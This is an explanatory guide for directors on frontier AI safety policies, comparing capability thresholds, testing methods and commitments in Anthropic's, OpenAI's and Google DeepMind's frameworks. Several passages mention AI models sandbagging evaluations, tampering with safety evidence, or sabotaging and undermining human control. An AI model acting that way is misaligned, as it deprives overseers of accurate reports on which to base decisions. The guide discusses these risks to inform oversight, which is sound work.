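# Responsible Scaling Policies: what they commit AI companies to, and how boards can read them

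## What is a Responsible Scaling Policy?

A Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out which dangerous abilities a developer of advanced AI watches for in its models, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and still uses the name for its own policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework. The generic term for these policies is "frontier safety policy".

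Responsible scaling policies mainly address catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms that AI could do, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Everyday problems with AI products, such as wrong answers and privacy, fall largely outside the policy. Anthropic describes the whole document as voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version in early December.

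### Why the promises are conditional

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it with a program that processes a vast body of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions. They don't program in its individual abilities, and nobody can yet get a full list of those abilities by examining the weights. Developers can expect a larger training run to produce a generally better model, but they have to test it to learn whether it can, for example, guide a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure. They use exam questions, trial tasks and outside experts who try to make it produce harmful output.

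That makes it hard to write safety rules in advance. Language models were essentially chat interfaces when the first policy appeared, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it announced the third version in February. By then they could browse the web, run code and carry out long chains of actions on their own. Precautions fit for the later models would have been far too heavy for the earlier ones, and applying the earlier models' precautions to the later ones would have been worse. Anthropic's solution was the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have Y in place first". The company fixes the trigger and the response early, but has to put the response in place only when a model sets off the trigger.

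The idea came largely from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that people who disagree about AI could still accept the same rule. The rule would halt development if dangerous abilities appeared, which should satisfy people who expect disaster, but let it continue until then, which should satisfy people who find the worry premature. METR said this would work only if the tests were accurate enough, and it conceded that the science was so new that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the early signs of danger without constant false alarms. Much of the later trouble with these policies stems from this need for accurate tests.

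### One commitment, step by step

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that is unusually good at biology. The developer's policy describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections. In Anthropic's policy, the threshold is roughly the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The developer tests the model against that description. If the evidence indicates that the model is well short of it, the developer can release the model under ordinary precautions.

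If the model can give that help, or might be able to, the developer needs two kinds of safeguards. The first keeps users from getting the help, by training the model to refuse, restricting who may use it and monitoring what they ask. According to METR, a developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model at all, even to its own staff. The second protects the weights from theft, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the monitoring and train it to stop refusing. If the developer cannot provide that protection, METR said it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough. With both safeguards in place, it can release the model, and METR expected the public to benefit, since the same knowledge would probably be useful in medical research.

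When a model reaches a threshold, the company usually releases it with more safeguards, so a director who hears that a model "hit a threshold" should not assume that the company held it back. Anthropic, for example, labels its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and has applied the stricter ASL-3 set to its more capable models since May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Claude Opus 4.6 ran under ASL-3. Its safeguards were real-time filters on conversations, manual vetting of any customer exempt from those filters, rewards for outsiders who found ways around them, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic was also selling Claude Sonnet 4, which was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry, under the lighter ASL-2 set.

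Testing looks like the simplest step on paper but has proved the hardest. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. In cases like this, Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that its models had reached the threshold. That choice is defensible, but it means that applying a threshold depends more on the judgement of people in the company than the if-then form suggests.

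### From one company to twelve

Anthropic's first policy is dated 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own proposal online. But Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the framework that inspired its approach. METR said a good policy should name the test results that would show further scaling to be unsafe, the protections needed to contain the danger, and the procedure for catching warning signs in time. It also wanted the developer to say whether it was prepared to pause if its protections didn't keep up with the danger, and how outsiders could check that it kept its word.

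METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. A month later, it edited the page after readers worried that it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A program that only plays chess was ASL-1, and the Claude models available at the time were ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed a low level of autonomy. The company left ASL-4 to be defined later. It also committed to pause if its models outran its safety measures, and called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest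 in the subject. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment in a rewrite of the policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI.

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined them later. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR had already listed twelve in the March 2025 edition, and Williams and Freund gave the same total a year later.

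METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed six of the other eight signatories as having no policy in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

METR also identified nine elements common among the twelve policies. All twelve describe safeguards on the use of a model, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often the company will test, and nine contain conditions for stopping a release. Only eight contain conditions for stopping development, and only seven express an intention to test in a way that brings out a model's full ability. METR recorded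 whether each element was present, and for accountability a stated intention was enough, so weak and strong promises count the same. It also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, but reserves the right to pause in others.

Frontier safety policies also differ in the risks they cover. Cohere's covers malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's also includes large-scale discrimination, so neither concentrates on catastrophic risks as Anthropic's does.

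### The documents around the policy

A policy is one of several documents that a developer may give outsiders, and they are easy to confuse. Anthropic has the most complete set.

| Document | Question to bring to it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | What has the company said it will do about catastrophic risk, and who decides? | In force until revised; nine versions since 2023 |
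| System card | What did the tests find out about this one model? | With each new model |
| Risk Report | How much risk do all the company's models pose together, given its safeguards? | Every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Which safety improvements is the company aiming for, and by what date? | Standing page with regular updates |
| Usage Policy | What may customers do with the models? | Standing rules |
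| Frontier Compliance Framework | How does the company meet its legal duties? | Standing document |

The two documents that readers most often need to tell apart are the system card and the Risk Report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports on tests of that model before its release. Its summary relies on the company's earlier assessment of a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, so a reader who has only the card sees only part of the argument. A Risk Report covers all publicly released models and the riskier of the models that the company uses only internally. It describes safeguards as well as abilities, and gives the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of novel chemical or biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty", and the risk in its other three categories as very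 low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes notes on unreleased models and a section with Claude's review of part of the assessment.

Other developers may have no equivalent. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

The Roadmap is a list of targets that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments, and it can change their dates. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September so that it could concentrate on more basic security improvements (Anthropic, 2026). In October, it reported that it had met another goal early by finishing an automated system for finding weaknesses in its filters.

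Anthropic's RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense. Statutes such as California's SB 53 define the term with specific thresholds, and Anthropic deals with those in separate compliance documents. The term can therefore cover different events in the RSP and in the compliance documents, which could mislead lawyers.

### Three kinds of board

The developer's own directors have the most direct interest. They need to know what the company has promised, which decisions will come to them, and whether they will hear bad news. In 2023, METR anticipated the hardest case, in which a developer continues past its own limits because less careful rivals are doing so. METR accepted that this might happen, but only if the company told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. A director can ask whether the current policy would lead the company to make that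 disclosure.

For the board of a company that buys from a developer, supply matters at least as much as safety. In 2023 Anthropic assured business customers that the policy would not disrupt the availability of its products, and compared it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A customer whose plans depended on the next model would want to have considered that possibility in advance. Safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. For example, biology filters may block a vaccine laboratory's work, so that it has to apply for an exemption. A policy on catastrophic risk is also poor evidence of how a vendor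 handles customer data or how often its product is wrong.

An institution that invests in a developer, such as a pension fund, is in a more awkward position because the promises that protect the public can cost the company revenue. Its directors want to know how much a promise could cost, how likely management is to keep it under pressure, and who would notice if management broke it. Williams and Freund write that under Anthropic's newer arrangements, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and independent review is compulsory only under narrow conditions. A fund with shares in several developers may not lose much money if a cautious company slows down and a careless one takes its place, but it is still exposed to the consequences of what the careless company does.

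## Which capabilities do the thresholds describe, and how is a crossing established?

A capability threshold is usually a sentence or two about what a model can do, or can help someone do. Each developer writes its own, so two companies with equally capable models can reach different conclusions. The current version of Anthropic's RSP has four thresholds. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, each with a High and a Critical level. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that a High model could worsen existing routes to severe harm and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

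The table paraphrases the three sets. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains by using the model.

| Area | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | **High:** gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | **Critical:** gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale. **Tracked:** gives them uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
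| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | None | **High:** removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | **Critical:** gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
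| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of AI | **High:** has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. **Critical:** is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | **Critical:** has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. **Critical:** can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
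| Misaligned AI (AI with goals its developer did not intend) | Has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception, in a setting that relies on it heavily, that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe is plausible | No threshold; under research | **Tracked:** is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control |
| Manipulation | None | None | **Critical (exploratory):** systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale |
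| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | No threshold; under research | Same levels as for known chemical and biological weapons |

The most obvious gap is that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic put cyberattacks on a separate list of abilities to investigate, and aimed to set a threshold in a later version. Version 3.4 has neither the list nor the threshold. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, when it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating for cybersecurity. The same hacking skills would not by themselves put a model over any threshold in Anthropic's policy, so a director who wants to know how Anthropic handles cyber risk has to look in its other documents.

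OpenAI's omissions result from its rules for choosing which capabilities to track. A capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also be new compared with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow harm that society could still correct therefore doesn't qualify, however large it is.

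OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying that it did not meet these criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had to respond but thought OpenAI should still track the risk. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information.

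Google's list covers the most areas but is the least specific. A GovAI staff member reviewed it in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and welcomed the Tracked levels because they call for action before a risk becomes severe. But the reviewer pointed out that the two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not explain, and that it was unclear what tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level. OpenAI's casualty and damage figures are crude, but they give outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

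Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model that is harmless in a small firm could cross the threshold inside an AI company, where it might influence how the company trains the model's successors or interfere with the evidence about their safety. A developer can therefore cross this threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more access and checking its work less.

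### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

This threshold has the widest consequences in Anthropic's policy. Models that cross it count as "highly capable", and the compulsory external review and the main commitments that depend on what competitors do apply only to them. As written, the threshold covers any field in which very fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, which is easier to measure and could speed up all the other dangers.

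A crossing can happen by replacement or by acceleration. Replacement means that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. Having this capability counts as a crossing even if the company dismisses no one.

The acceleration threshold has more conditions. For it to be crossed, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

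"Double the rate" means making two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient. Together these are worth 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power with the old methods, which Anthropic calls a 9× effective scaleup. Because this growth compounds, two such years give 9 × 9 = 81. Double the rate is therefore 81× in one year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18×.

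Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress. Extending its example shows why. Suppose AI tools make every researcher twice as productive and, on a generous assumption, efficiency then improves twice as fast, by 9× a year instead of 3×. Computing power still grows by 3×, because it depends on chips and data centres. The total is 27×, one and a half times the baseline rate. Doubling the rate would mean reaching 81×, and with the same growth in computing power that would require a 27× gain in efficiency, or three years of normal gains in one. In practice the total would probably be below 27×, since researchers with twice as many ideas need more computing power to test them. A company that announces AI has doubled its engineers' output may therefore still be well short of this threshold.

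Because its threshold includes the word "expect", Anthropic can declare a crossing based on a forecast, before the faster progress shows up in its models. Google's acceleration level applies only after progress has sped up. OpenAI has a leading indicator, the superhuman research scientist, and a lagging one that requires a fivefold speed-up over 2024. Anthropic's twofold trigger looks stricter than OpenAI's, although the companies use different baselines. Outsiders can't easily check a forecast, however. Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, and it has less direct evidence for this estimate as more of its research depends on AI.

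### How the wording changed

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold three times since May 2025.

| Version | What counts as a crossing | Baseline for the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Separate thresholds for fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and for an observed or projected year of scaling worth two | Average rate from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
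| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace the research staff, or Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress, plausibly because of AI | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the trend must now seem "likely" to bring greater acceleration, where 3.1 had "could" | That expected rate, and also the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without such help |

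Version 2.2 had the most definite numbers. Anthropic estimated that computing power for leading models had grown 4.2× a year, that better algorithms contributed another 2.8×, and improvements made after the main training run roughly 3×. Multiplied together, these give about 35× a year. Two years of progress in one year would be 35 squared, or roughly 1,000×. The 9× and 81× in later versions only illustrate the meaning of "double", and Anthropic no longer gives a figure for the baseline in the policy.

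On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for entry-level research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect two weeks later, dropped the threshold. The timing was awkward, but the threshold had mainly required Anthropic to explain how it was containing misaligned models. The company had already promised reports on sabotage risk for all its models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 added a threshold for sabotage. Still, the policy lost an early warning of automated research. Anthropic accepts in the current version that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

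In version 3.0, "compress two years" of progress into one could have referred to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic settled on capabilities in version 3.1 and replaced the historical baseline with an estimate of how fast progress would be without AI.

The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress to 3× a year, but AI systems doing research brought it back up to 9×. That is two years of progress at the slower rate in one year, so AI has doubled the speed, which would have met version 3.1's test of speed. Version 3.4 compares the new rate with the fastest sustained progress before AI's help. If that was also 9× a year, the test requires 81×, and 9× falls far short. Anthropic argues that in such a case progress might simply continue at the same speed, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive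 self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace.

That reasoning fits the stated purpose. But AI could account for half of all progress without meeting the acceleration test, and every change to that test in July made a crossing harder to declare. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because the company publishes each version with a list of changes, outsiders can at least see that the threshold changed. Its directors, who approve the changes, can also ask how close the best internal model was to meeting the old definition when management proposed the new one.

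### How a company decides that a model has crossed

Most assessments start with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, because developers can run them on every new model. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the initial idea to release, and include questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that exceeds it may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. It treats the result as the minimum the model can do, since someone may later find a way to make it perform better.

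A human uplift trial compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. This tests the model's usefulness to a novice more directly than an exam does, because a high score on questions about viruses does not show that a novice could grow one. The result depends on what the group without the model may use. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy specified the online resources of 2023, and assumed attackers with funding, up to a year to work and no specialist knowledge. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google uses a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines matter because a company that compared each model only with the one before could find a small increase every time, while the total help available to an attacker became very large. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

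Trials are slow and expensive, so OpenAI reserves them for what it calls deep dives, in which experts may also try to get harmful help from the model and outside organisations may assess it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, then weighs the evidence and can ask for more. A model that passes the preset score may therefore still be judged not to have reached the threshold. For automated research, Google also looks at how much its own work has sped up. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a fair guide to what the model can do.

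The burden of proof can matter more than the choice of test. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. This meant identifying the most likely ways of causing harm, presenting strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, showing that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw out those skills, and forecasting how results might change before the next assessment. If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It expected there might be long periods when it could neither demonstrate a dangerous ability nor rule it out.

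Version 3.4 no longer has a general rule that uncertainty alone counts as a crossing. Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds, and its Risk Reports must discuss whether it believes it has crossed each threshold. The company can still choose to be cautious when the evidence is unclear. This change matters more to a director than most of the rewording, because the evidence about the most advanced models is usually unclear.

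Safety margins are meant to cover the time between assessments. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold margin of scaling between a tested model and the danger level. At the growth rate of 35× a year that Anthropic later estimated, that margin covers about six months of progress. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it did not think the science was mature enough to support a precise margin. It also disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin. It replaced the margin with an informal forecast, with a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of other improvements.

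Google sets "alert thresholds" low enough to give warning before a model reaches a Critical level. When a model triggers one, the company studies how close the model is to that level. If it concludes that the model is still far from it and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test was too easy, but a board should want to know how often it has happened, because a company could keep changing its thresholds until no model triggered them.

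### When models pass the tests

A test is saturated when models score at or near the maximum. It can then no longer show that a model is safely below a threshold, or how far the model's ability exceeds the test's hardest questions. The quick biology tests that Anthropic's models had mostly passed by February 2026 are one example.

Hacking tests ran into the same limit in the summer. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, an article on jopr.org, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score is strong evidence of skill, but no single test can establish that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns many well-defended critical systems in the real world. OpenAI also used private tests and expert assessments.

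OpenAI reached its conclusion in two steps. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on results from the previous few days and the views of experts. After more tests, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that the model met the threshold. OpenAI tightened its security after the first announcement. If it had waited for the second, Astra would have spent more than three weeks in development under ordinary precautions.

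The public descriptions of the result were looser than the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems", while the framework specifies critical systems and flaws of all severity levels. OpenAI may only have been trying to write plainly, but a director who wants to know what a company found should read the threshold alongside the announcement.

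Low scores can also mislead, because a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists this as a subject for research and says it would respond either by finding a way to draw out the model's real ability or by assuming a cautious upper limit. Anthropic warns that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, the company will have to consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. Harder tests won't solve that problem, because it puts the scores themselves in doubt.

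### Descriptions or numbers

All three companies define most of their thresholds in words and leave the choice of tests for later. In 2023, METR asked for policies to name the test results at which further scaling would be unsafe, and Anthropic at first tried to do this. It stopped in October 2024, arguing that preset tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

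The policy's first year gave some support to this view. Anthropic found that it had replaced the autonomy tests specified in the policy with ones it considered better, and that on one reading it should have amended the policy first. It had also finished a round of evaluations three days late because its staff were improving them. In both cases, strict rules made improving the tests a possible breach. A threshold that describes a capability also stays meaningful for longer than one based on a test score. Helping an undergraduate build a weapon is as dangerous in 2026 as it was in 2023, but a high score on a 2023 test may now mean very little.

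Thresholds written as descriptions leave a company to interpret its own words, often when it has a valuable product ready to sell. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out a related problem with OpenAI's framework, which contains almost nothing about the actual tests, so readers have to look for them in system cards. Once a card is published, readers can judge whether the tests were good, but they can't know whether the company would have accepted a worse result.

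OpenAI may also reword its thresholds soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework after Astra came close to the Critical level and a security incident involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

A company can keep a written description as its threshold and also publish, before testing, the results that would lead it to conclude that a model had crossed it. Anthropic came close to this in version 2.2 of its policy, when it committed to describing such results where possible. OpenAI already sets scores in advance but does not list them in its framework. A company that published them could still explain why a high score was misleading, but it would have to do so in public, against a standard it had set before it knew the result. Publishing the results in advance,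 combined with the old rule that a developer must treat a model as over the threshold unless it can show otherwise, would give a board much firmer evidence than either a description or a test score alone.

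## What does Anthropic's policy commit the company to do?

Anthropic's firmest promises concern what it will publish and who will see it. It also promises to keep the safeguards it already has. For models more dangerous than today's, it relies mostly on goals it sets itself, promises that depend on what its competitors do, and recommendations to the industry.

These terms are from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, but that date does not mark a new version. After mid-November, Anthropic changed the page's subtitle, which had introduced the policy as "anticipating and securing against emerging threats", to call it "a voluntary framework", the term the policy already used.

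### Commitments, goals and recommendations

The policy's main provisions fall into four classes.

| Class | Main contents | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral commitments: Anthropic will do these whatever its competitors do | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, and widen them for models that could help develop novel ones. Publish Risk Reports. Obtain outside review in certain cases. Maintain a Roadmap, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly annual outside check on procedure | Anthropic can amend the policy |
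| Competitor-contingent commitments: these apply only if rivals are in a stated position | Delay development and release in two situations, and try to match a rival's better safeguard in another | Anthropic needs evidence about its rivals |
| Self-graded goals | Meet the dated targets in the Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic can change or retire a goal |
| Recommendations to the industry | Make a strong argument, at each threshold, that the developer has contained the risk | They bind nobody |

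The "unilateral" commitments do not depend on competitors, but Anthropic can change any of them with its board's approval, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. It revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. The annual outside reviewer assesses whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

### The table with three columns

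Anthropic's policy includes a table with the four capability thresholds in the left column. The middle column summarises what the company plans to do about each one, whatever its competitors do. The right column lists what Anthropic recommends every frontier developer do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

Only the middle column describes Anthropic's own plans. The company explains the split as a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore uses the right column to guide its planning and lobbying but does not promise to follow it unilaterally. Readers can easily mistake the right column for a list of promises because it has the policy's most demanding language.

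In the right column, Anthropic asks developers for strong arguments that their models are safe, and mentions particular controls only as likely ways to support those arguments. It had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for models that did not exist yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle, and expected it to have some influence on the company's choices. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide whether every frontier developer's arguments are strong enough, but for now it judges its own.

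Some entries in the middle column are also less firm than their wording suggests. In a footnote, Anthropic describes the column as an overview of commitments from elsewhere in the policy and from related documents, with no additional plans. Some of the entries come from the Roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments, so "We will" can introduce either a firm duty or a self-graded goal.

### One row in full: automated AI research

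The difference between the two columns is widest for automated AI research.

| Concern | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends every developer be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers | Theft will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if the thieves have the backing of a leading state |
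| Misuse by customers | Become better at finding ways around its own filters than the outsiders it pays to look for them | Even well-resourced and well-staffed groups would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably |
| Insiders | Keep records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems | Even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
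| Misaligned models | Assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings | The models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, even allowing for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence |

The middle column lists work to be done, and the right column lists results. Anthropic could finish every security project and still be unable to argue that its weights are safe from theft by a foreign government. The recommended protection is roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund say this level would protect the weights against state-level attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to reach it. The company expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

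Anthropic's commitments are much closer to its recommendations for known chemical and biological weapons. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects these to meet its recommendations continuously, although it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. It expects something similar for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, where it mainly plans to report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on its own monitoring. For novel weapons, it promises to apply protections as strong as ASL-3 across more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat early. It again recommends roughly Security Level 4 for these weapons, but does not say it expects to meet that standard.

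Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had already met the threshold in the row on automated AI research. The company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and was still "evaluating the implications".

In its Roadmap, Anthropic said this level of automation was plausible as soon as early 2027 and that it expected to have achieved most of the related goals by then. Two of those goals, the comprehensive records of AI development and an automated system for investigating attacks, were not due until 1 January 2027. The policy sets no deadline for the work in the middle column, so declaring the threshold met before finishing that work does not break a promise. But Anthropic's directors should know which parts are unfinished.

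### What a Risk Report has to contain

Publishing Risk Reports is the most concrete duty in the policy, because the reports have a timetable and required contents. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. The latest came out on 14 August 2026, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as they stood on a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this allowance in July to avoid rushed analysis of recent changes, and used all 30 days for its August report, which had a coverage date of 15 July. A reader should check that date first, because a report may leave out a model that the company released or began using internally just afterwards.

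Besides the publicly available models, a report must cover any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The rule for internal models doesn't mention weapons, so Anthropic could leave out an internal model that was unusually good at biology, as long as it posed no greater risk from misalignment or automated research.

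Anthropic must publish separate risk analyses of some models between reports. When it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. When it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Because the 30 days start from that determination rather than from when staff start using the model, a slow assessment delays publication.

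Anthropic must explain which threats it considered and why it chose them, present its evidence about each model, and assess how well the safeguards work. It must also assess the risk that remains, from each threat and overall, before it weighs the benefits. Its August report presented the argument on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. With that format, a director can ask which claim the company is least sure of.

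Anthropic doesn't have to meet its own recommendations to the industry, which appear in the right column of the table. But when it discusses each threshold, it must state publicly, where relevant, whether it believes it is meeting them.

In each report, Anthropic must also describe notable changes to its safeguards, cases in which it missed or changed a Roadmap goal, and its decisions to start using riskier internal models since the previous report. Anthropic can depart from the safeguards it describes, but it must report that it has done so, usually in the next Risk Report. It says only that it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

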